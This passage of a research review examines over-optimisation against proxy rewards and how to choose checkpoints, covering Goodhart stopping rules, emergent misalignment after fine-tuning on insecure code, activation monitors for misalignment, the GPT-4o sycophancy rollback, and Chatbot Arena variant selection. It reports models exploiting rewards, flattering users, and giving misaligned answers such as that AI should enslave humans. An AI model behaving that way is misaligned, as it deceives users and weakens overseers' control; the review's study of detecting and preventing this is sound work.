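Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule for a developer who has no gold score but knows roughly how wrong the proxy can be. They work with small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent has to cross, and describe the agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each place. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in the space that contains this solid. The further the behaviour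 lies in that direction, the higher the reward.

At first, training on the proxy moves the agent straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rewards rise. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

The rule follows from the angles. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the agent's path and the proxy, and let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the path. It starts to fall when that angle exceeds 90°, which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy's current rate of gain as a share of the highest possible rate, the agent should stop as soon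 as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{highest possible rate}.$$

With a $\theta$ of 10°, training stops when the proxy's rate of gain drops below 17% of the maximum. With 30° the threshold is 50%, and with 60° it is 87%. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

If $\theta$ is an upper bound, the true reward cannot fall before the stop. If the proxy's rate of gain also only decreases along the path, the rule picks the point with the best worst case. Setting $\theta$ too high makes training stop earlier than necessary, while setting it too low removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as training without any rule.

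Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and training settings. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the rule prevented all of these falls. However, stopping also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is deliberately pessimistic and stops as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ would fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise.

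I doubt that anyone could apply the rule directly to a large language model. The developer would have to measure distances between behaviours in an enormous space and put a bound on $\theta$. Expert judgements could supply the bound, but a developer with enough of them could monitor the gold score instead. In the experiments on language models, the proxy also kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ while the gold reward fell. If $d$ were the measure of distance, a rule that stops training when the proxy's rise slows might never take effect. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which uses a different distance.

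### Stopping image models

Developers of image generators have often dealt with over-optimisation by stopping training early, but have said little about how they chose when to stop. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, which passes the gradient of the reward back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This raises rewards very quickly, but it can ruin the model just as fast. An early version produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Randomly varying the number of denoising steps the gradient passes through dealt with that collapse.

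Another problem remained with rewards such as an aesthetic score, which rates how attractive a picture is regardless of the prompt. Above a certain reward, the pictures could stop matching their prompts, so Prabhudesai and colleagues ended training at the seventh epoch.

Testing on new prompts alone would not have exposed this problem, because an attractive picture of the wrong animal could score just as well as one of the right animal. When AlignProp was trained for 100 epochs with the aesthetic reward and animal names as prompts, the high reward carried over almost completely to new animals. It reached 8.94 on the training animals and 8.71 on the new ones, compared with 5.73 and 5.64 for the original model.

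In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that HPSv2, a learned preference model, sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. They also stopped early and report that this reduced the problem, but they do not explain how they chose the stopping point or show results from a longer run. Their report gets some support from GenEval, a separate test of whether the right objects appear in the picture, which rose from 79.0 to 82.9 after training on the reward. FID worsened from 22.5 to 32.2, which they attribute to a change in the kind of image the model produces.

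A better reward could make the choice of checkpoint less haphazard. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, propose TextNorm, which checks whether a picture fits its own prompt better than similar prompts with a different meaning. For a picture $y$, its prompt $x_0$ and contrasting prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the calibrated reward is

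$$\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(x_i,y)/\tau}},$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. Suppose the prompt asks for two dogs and $\tau$ is 0.1:

| Picture | Reward for "two dogs" | Reward for "three dogs" | Reward for "two cats" | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

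Picture A has the higher original reward, but it would score nearly as high if the prompt asked for three dogs. The calibrated reward is higher for picture B.

Kim and colleagues collected human labels for 27,500 images and measured how often a reward ranks an image that people called good above one they called bad for the same prompt. PickScore, a learned preference model, did so 76.4% of the time. Adding contrasting prompts written by a language model raised the figure to 78.0%, and combining PickScore with a second preference model, ImageReward, raised it to 82.2%, so most of the improvement came from the second model. With random contrasting prompts, the figure fell to 64.1%.

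The calibrated reward was used both to train Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to choose the checkpoint. The selection rule counts how many generated images score higher than the original model's and keeps the earliest checkpoint at which this count peaks. A count is less sensitive than an average to occasional large errors in the reward. Five wrongly high scores among 100 images can raise the average a lot, but they can add at most five to the count.

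After supervised fine-tuning on high-reward images, human raters preferred TextNorm's images for fit to the prompt about twice as often as those from competing methods, and image quality was about the same. Reinforcement learning improved fit more but made the images look worse, which Kim and colleagues suspect happened because the labels behind the reward mainly concerned fit. Their comparison does not separate the effects of better training and better checkpoint selection.

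### A stopping rule tested in a simulator

The medical and science runs suggest evaluating the model externally at intervals and stopping training when the score falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to cloud platforms, where many customers' training jobs share processors. When a job's external evaluation score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer.

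In the reported results, 98.3% of the jobs that EvalStop ended were over-optimising, and it caught 99.3% of all over-optimising jobs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3%.

But these figures come from simulated training curves, which Zhang and colleagues generated from formulas, not from real training runs. In 60% of the jobs trained on a learned reward, the evaluation score rises, peaks between about 55% and 75% of the way through, and then declines. In the other 40%, it rises to the end, apart from noise. A rule that detects declines will do well on curves built either to decline or to keep rising. The experiment shows what the rule would save if real jobs behaved like this, but it isn't evidence that they do.

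Real runs can also level off, and the rule is much less reliable when they do. If a model's quality has stopped changing and its evaluations differ only through independent noise, any three consecutive evaluations have a one in six chance of being in falling order. The chance that this happens at least once in ten evaluations is 77%. Stopping does little harm if the model would not have improved further, but it does real harm if the plateau is temporary.

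The simulations are more useful for deciding how often to evaluate. With an evaluation after every 5% of the run, the rule saved 24% of the planned computation. At the default interval of 15% it saved about 10%, and at 30% it saved less than 1%, because the run was nearly over by the time the score had fallen twice. Frequent evaluations also help a developer who finishes the run and then chooses a checkpoint, because the score may peak between two widely spaced evaluations.

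### Signals from the training log

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* avoids the expense of outside evaluations by using only training records. It selects checkpoints by recent rewards on the questions the model is least certain about, measuring uncertainty as the average NLL of the model's own answers. The rationale is that every decent checkpoint gets the easy questions right, so the hard ones are more useful for comparing checkpoints.

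The evidence is thin. The study trained three models of at most 1 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, saved ten checkpoints per run and repeated each run with three random seeds. For models trained on GSM8K, it compared the selected checkpoints with the last ones on four harder tests. The error bars overlap in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is Falcon3-1B on MATH-500, which scored 20.2 ± 0.6 with the selected checkpoint and 17.5 ± 0.9 with the last.

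The selected checkpoints averaged 19.2% over all 12, and the last ones averaged 18.5%. About two thirds of that gain comes from AMC 2023, a test with 50 problems, so each is worth 2 points. The method might still be worth using, since it adds almost no overhead and did no worse on average than selecting by validation reward (18.4%). But three seeds on very small models can't establish a gain of 0.7 points.

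The method also has a limitation that larger experiments would not remove, which is that it uses the same reward that trains the model, only averaged differently. This is reasonable when the reward checks a mathematical answer, since the check is rarely wrong. But if the reward comes from a judge that can give undeserved high scores to answers with tidy headings, it can do so on hard questions too.

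### Why the errors have to differ

A second score is useful for stopping only if it falls when quality falls, which depends on how much of the first score's error it shares. Suppose that between two checkpoints the true quality drops by 3 points while the training judge's overrating of the answers grows by 15, so the judge's score rises by 12. If a second judge shares a fraction $s$ of the new error, its score changes by $-3 + 15s$, which is zero at $s = 0.2$ and positive above that. If quality instead drops by 20 points while the overrating grows by 25, the second judge's score still falls for any $s$ below 0.8. Slow declines like the medical one are therefore much harder to catch than collapses.

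So the most accurate second score isn't always the best one. A larger judge from the same family as the first may grade ordinary answers better and still overrate answers that exploit the first judge's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues sensibly took their gold judge from a different developer, but both judges graded against the same list of criteria, so neither score could reflect a fault that no criterion covered.

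A crude score can be good enough for deciding when to stop training if it measures something the reward does not measure. With an aesthetic reward, even a rough measure of how well the images match the prompt should fall when they stop matching it. When Huang and colleagues trained an image model too hard on likeness to a subject, the images' CLIP similarity to the prompt fell clearly while the likeness score rose.

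Before relying on a second score, a developer can have people grade a few hundred outputs and check whether the score overrates the same ones as the training reward. The outputs should come from late checkpoints. The starting model has not yet learned to exploit the reward, so both scores can match human grades on its outputs and still be wrong about later ones.

The second score also has to stay out of the training objective. Even then, a developer who keeps adjusting the training recipe until that score looks good may exploit its errors, so a project with many runs needs fresh human judgements from time to time.

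## Experiments: stopping before a language model becomes misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on examples that are bad in one narrow way, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. As with the sofa, the model learns more from its reference inputs than the developer wanted, but here it learns a broad tendency instead of an incidental detail.

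Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability and did not mention it. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the examples matters more than their content.

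Validation loss is unlikely to reveal misalignment, because the held-out examples of insecure code have the same flaw as the training examples. The developer can instead test each checkpoint on unrelated questions and use the results to choose one, as long as the test isn't also used for training, which could make its results unreliable.

### The last safe checkpoint

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested early stopping on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, nearly always with two random seeds. Each run was one pass through 5,400 examples, or about 40 steps.

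The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun and shooting. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

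Any fine-tuning can wear down a model's alignment a little, so Schreiber and Goldstein looked at the gap between the average scores of the secure and insecure versions. They counted a run as misaligned if this gap was statistically significant at the end. That happened in 7 of 23 runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected with both seeds. For each affected run, they went back from the final checkpoint to the latest one without a significant gap:

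| Model | Seed | Gap at the end | Last safe step | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

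The skill here is writing insecure code on held-out tasks, measured as a share of what the model had learned by the end of the run. In five of the seven runs, the developer could have avoided misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. The average kept across all seven runs is 93%. Stopping at a fixed step would be a poor substitute for testing, since one of the two Qwen3-235B runs stayed safe for twice as long as the other, even though they differ only in their random seed.

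These models were "overtrained" in an unusual sense, because each saw every example only once. Repetition therefore can't be the cause, as it is when a model over-memorises after ten epochs. The theory of fast and slow directions doesn't obviously apply either, because the last thing these models learned was a broad tendency rather than the details of single examples.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final version of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't choose an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

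### Does the skill really come first?

Betley and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps, with five seeds. The secure and insecure versions differed in their coding before step 40, but their alignment test results differed only from about step 40. The coding skill kept improving after that, however. They describe the skill and the misalignment as closely intertwined, and expect that simple changes to training will not be enough.

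The two sets of results agree more than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, the skill starts to appear before the misalignment. The conclusions differ on whether the model has learned enough of the skill by then for the developer to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein's percentages suggest that it often has for insecure code.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide more direct counter-evidence. Across several models and datasets, misalignment usually rose steadily as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, and found no convincing case where one run was better aligned than another and had an equal or lower loss. If this pattern is general, stopping early improves alignment only by giving up some learning. However, the loss can keep falling after a skill has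 levelled off, so both findings can be true.

### Where stopping fails

Early stopping failed most clearly on medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless answers to medical questions, and all 12 became misaligned on the main benchmark. None made 90% of its progress before becoming misaligned. For 11 models, the last safe step was between 1 and 4, when they had made 39% of their progress on average and 72% at best. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. Progress here means the fall in training loss rather than the gain in skill, so the 39% isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code.

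Part of this failure may come from the test. The benchmark has a category on human safety and welfare, so a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice may score badly there just by doing what it learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) don't count harmful answers within the training domain as emergent misalignment, and they remove test questions that overlap with it. Similarity of format also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports significant drops in misalignment when the data changes from advice-seeking to coding, or the other way round. Still, this explanation offers little reassurance to a developer who wants a model that is safe outside its task, because all 12 cases failed.

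When no checkpoint is good enough, the developer has to change the training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several ways to do so and favours mixing carefully selected safety examples into the data. A KL penalty also reduced misalignment, but it kept models from learning tasks that differed a lot from their original behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein also ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In 13 of the insecure-code runs, the model became less truthful. In 11 of these, an earlier checkpoint avoided the decline and kept 99% of the skill on average. In the other two, the model became less truthful as it learned the skill or before. The last checkpoint before the decline was step 3 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 5.9% of the skill, and step 12 for Llama-3.1-70B, with none.

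With medical advice, seven models became less truthful, and four of them had a safe checkpoint at 90% or more of the progress. Schreiber and Goldstein report this as 67%, but they leave out the model with no safe checkpoint, and including it lowers the figure to 57%.

Of the 15 insecure-code runs that failed at least one of the two tests, only 5 failed both, so a developer who uses only one will miss many of the failures the other would catch. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 looks safe until step 36 on the alignment benchmark alone. If it must also pass TruthfulQA, the developer has to go back to step 3 and lose nearly all of the skill. Requiring both tests lowers the average share of the skill kept across the seven runs in the table from 93% to about 80%, entirely because of this run.

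Even two tests may be too few. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, though some of those differences may be chance because the researchers used one seed per run. Adding tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless checkpoint, the chance that at least one flags it is 34%.

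Some early-stopped models also still misbehaved under adversarial prompts, so stopping early can hide a harmful tendency without removing it.

### What counts as safe

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its gap is not statistically significant. This is a weak definition, because even a large gap can be non-significant if the measurement is noisy. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 counts as unaffected because its final gap of 1.34 points had a p-value of 0.205, while Qwen3-235B counts as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02. The p-value for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.4 points, so its true gap could be zero, or it could be larger than the one DeepSeek-V3.1 had with the same seed.

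The noise probably comes from the small number of usable answers. Betley and colleagues found that a base model (one without training as an assistant) answered every question with code after this kind of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein leave such answers out of their scores. Under their definition, a checkpoint counts as safe more easily when it has fewer usable answers. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to be below some tolerable gap, such as half a point.

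Searching backwards adds to the problem. Suppose a model is already misaligned at its last three checkpoints, and the test detects this 70% of the time at each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the three passes, which ends the search at a misaligned checkpoint. The search therefore tends to choose checkpoints that are too late. New prompts would expose some of these mistakes, but the evidence that the chosen steps are safe comes from the same 240 prompts used to choose them.

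Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe steps after the fact, which isn't a flaw in itself because a developer can also finish a run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Their comparison with secure code is harder to copy, because someone who doesn't know that a dataset contains bad examples has no clean version of it to train on. The reported step numbers also need some caution, because Schreiber and Goldstein describe saving a checkpoint every five steps, but every safe step in the table is a multiple of four.

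The choice of judge adds uncertainty to these results. On 100 completions, scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini differed by 2.27 points on average, more than most of the gaps in the table. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of their agreement, was 0.63, just under the conventional minimum of 0.667. Systematic misreading of one kind of answer would be a bigger problem than random disagreement, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not rescore each model with the second judge.

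The main result is still plausible. DeepSeek-V3.1 ended with gaps of 3 to 4 points, which noise is unlikely to explain, and in the run with seed 100 the gap stayed near zero up to step 8. The exact safe step is much less certain for the runs that ended with gaps of about one point.

Other researchers have cited the study mainly as evidence that emergent misalignment is uncommon. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) accepts the figure of 2 in 12 models as a limit on how general the phenomenon is. But that figure applies only to insecure code, and the medical runs show how much the results depend on the data.

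### Watching the activations

Testing behaviour at every checkpoint requires generating and judging many answers. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt.

They first find a direction in the activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For harmlessness, they run the starting model on 30 questions under five instructions to be safe and five instructions to ignore safety. The direction $d_t$ is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, scaled to length one. At checkpoint $k$ they run the model on 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation $\bar h$ has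 moved along each direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t.$$

A random forest, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past cases, estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. An estimate above 6% triggers the alarm.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a detector for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on four datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 had a rate above 6%. The detectors missed 4 of these (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms among the other 251 (2.0%). Detectors that used only the training loss missed 102 of the 217 (47%).

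These error rates are low partly because most of the cases were clear. The true label comes from at most 72 answers, and with all 72 it takes five misaligned answers to label a checkpoint dangerous. A model with a true rate of 4% would get that label about one time in six. If many checkpoints lay near the threshold, no detector could match such labels 98% of the time. On a further dataset of reckless sports advice, the detectors missed 6.2%, and all six missed checkpoints had measured rates between 6% and 8.4%.

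The alarm also gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. A developer who ends the run at the alarm and keeps the last weights will therefore usually keep a misaligned model. The alarm works better as a signal to go back and test earlier checkpoints properly.

The detectors are much less reliable when the new run differs from the ones used for calibration:

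| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Same models, new datasets | 1.8% |
| Training all the weights instead of small added matrices | about 22% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), detector from the smaller models | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), detector from the smaller models | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), recalibrated | 16.4% |
| Medical advice, with none in the calibration data | 85% to 100% for three of four models |

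The detectors also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

The medical result arises because a random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't predict a rate above 6% if almost none of the outcomes it learned from were that high. When Nghiem and colleagues left out both the harmful-advice and the sports data, three of the four models had three or fewer dangerous calibration checkpoints, and their detectors missed every dangerous checkpoint. The fourth, Mistral, had 65, and its detector missed only 1.9%. With the sports data restored, the detectors missed 7.6% overall, even though they still had no medical, legal or financial advice to learn from.

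Internal signals that ignore these traits have done worse. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and tracked the size of the gradients and sudden turns in the weight changes. Neither reliably coincided with the start of misalignment. In Nghiem and colleagues' own comparison, monitoring the size of the weight changes missed at least 17% of dangerous checkpoints. Benign training can also change a model a lot, so it helps to know the direction of the change.

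The detector could save a lot of testing for someone who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, but it saves none for a single run. Calibration requires first training the model on several other datasets, including some that make it misaligned, and judging its answers at every checkpoint.

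## Observation: released models chosen by preference scores

Researchers running an experiment can train a model twice and change one thing, but outsiders studying a company's released model see only the version it chose and whatever it publishes about the choice. Two cases from the spring of 2025 are unusually well documented. In one, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days. In the other, researchers counted the unreleased models that companies were testing on a public leaderboard.

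### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single new model. It trained that model with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

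OpenAI then tested the finished candidate. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and OpenAI compares their reactions with those to the old one. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

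OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company's release process had no test for it. The model had good scores, and the company decided to launch it despite a few testers' unfavorable impressions.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

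### A fault in training and a fault in selection

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to training that relied too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, it also faulted its decision to launch the model. These are separate faults, because better training would have produced a better candidate, but OpenAI could still have protected users from the bad one by not releasing it.

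According to OpenAI, the training went wrong because the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Suppose, for example, that the combined reward is 0.10 higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, and that each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.06. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.04, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and reinforcement learning starts to push the model towards flattery.

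The selection went wrong because a developer training on a reward needs a second, independent score, and the A/B tests could not provide one. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, a model trained on that feedback will do well in a test that measures it. Only the staff's impressions suggested a problem, and OpenAI overrode them.

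OpenAI's account of how it chose the model is more reliable than its account of how training made the model sycophantic, because it knows what it saw before the launch and what it decided. Its explanation of the sycophancy is only an "early assessment". It published no figures and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward rather than the other changes.

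Hindsight can also make the testers' unease look like stronger evidence than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If they usually have some complaint, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, and a company that always deferred to it would release very little.

OpenAI was choosing between a new candidate and the model already in use. It doesn't say in its accounts how it picked the candidate from its training run, or whether it tested intermediate checkpoints. The accounts are therefore evidence about using a preference signal to approve a release, a coarser choice than picking one of ten checkpoints.

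OpenAI announced changes to both training and selection. For training, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy. Most of the other changes concern selection:

- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
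- Hands-on testing by staff counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers, who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

Blocking a launch on behaviour alone is the most important of these, because it stops a high average preference from outweighing a specific fault. This is like setting a minimum likeness for an image model's checkpoints and ranking only those that pass. But both accounts appeared within about a week of the rollback, so they describe intentions rather than results.

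### Twenty-seven variants before one release

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a vote.

Companies could also test unreleased models on the site under code names and see the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found 16 more Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The method is approximate, and for a few variants the attribution depends on a single answer,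 but most of the Meta models identified themselves repeatedly.

These counts show how many chances a company had to get a good score, but not how much it gained from them. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. They also don't know how the variants differed, so the 27 could include checkpoints of one run, separate fine-tuning runs or both.

To measure the gain, the researchers entered their own models. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They submitted the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

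The 17-point gap in the first result could easily be due to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so those two versions probably did differ in quality. The identical pair does show how closely packed the leaderboard was, since a 17-point difference could move a model four places.

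### How much of the lead is luck

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect but report the result inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation only drew numbers from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. In their own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

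The two sides disagree much less about luck than these figures suggest. Each vote between equally good models carries the same amount of information, so a score from $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. For 50 identical models, Singh and colleagues' formula then gives an average gain of 18 points from picking the highest score. The formula overestimates this gain, and the exact average is about 14 points, close to the operators' 11.

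They disagree about variants that really differ. The table shows what to expect when a company tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and publishes the best score. The second row uses a standard deviation of 20 points between the variants' true scores, a value that Singh and colleagues chose as an illustration:

| Variants | Best score above the average variant | From real differences | From luck |
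|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| True scores vary by 20 points | 42 points | 38 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues count all 42 points as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note presenting the Arena's side, objects that this confuses bias with the real gain from choosing a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The note is right about the statistics. When a company releases the winner, users get a model that voters do prefer, and its score is only about 4 points too high.

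The comparison between companies can still be unfair. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a company whose models are weaker on average ranks above a stronger rival because it tests many models and the rival tests only one. LMArena denies that it favoured anyone. It says that every company could test as many models as capacity allowed, that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some companies knew they could submit several models. Both claims can be true, because open access to testing helps only developers who know about it and have many models to test.

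LMArena also correctly points out that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive, but it fades gradually. If the score pools old and new votes, the 13 points in the first row fall to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and to 6 after 3,000.

### When voters prefer the wrong thing

Collecting new votes can't fix the problem when voters' preferences are a poor guide to quality. The 38 points in the table mean only that Arena voters prefer the model, and a company can increase that preference without making the model more useful.

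Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. With no Arena conversations in the mixture, the model beat Llama-3.1-8B on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. With 30% Arena conversations it won on 42.7% of the prompts, and with 70% it won on 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% for the three mixtures, respectively.

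LMArena objects that a language model, not people, judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result is weak evidence about real Arena scores. The MMLU figures are also weak evidence of overfitting, because nobody would expect training on conversations to improve multiple-choice scores. But private testing does give companies conversations as well as scores, and some prompts repeat. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company that has seen one month's prompts has already seen a small part of the next month's test.

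Llama 4 is an example of a model chosen for this kind of preference. In its April 2025 launch announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta gave Llama 4 Maverick an Arena score of 1,417 and said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 variants and then released one model, which ranked second.

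The downloadable Maverick was a different model from the Arena version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was customised to optimise for human preference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, which show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

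Luck in voting is very unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places. The gap mostly reflects a difference between two models, and correcting for the number of variants would not have revealed that difference. The published score was probably a fair measure of what voters thought of the experimental version, but it didn't describe the released model.

Meta's intentions are less clear. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the Arena had no specific rule against customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. Meta said it experiments with many versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what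 to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms to start his own company, but his description matches what LMArena found.

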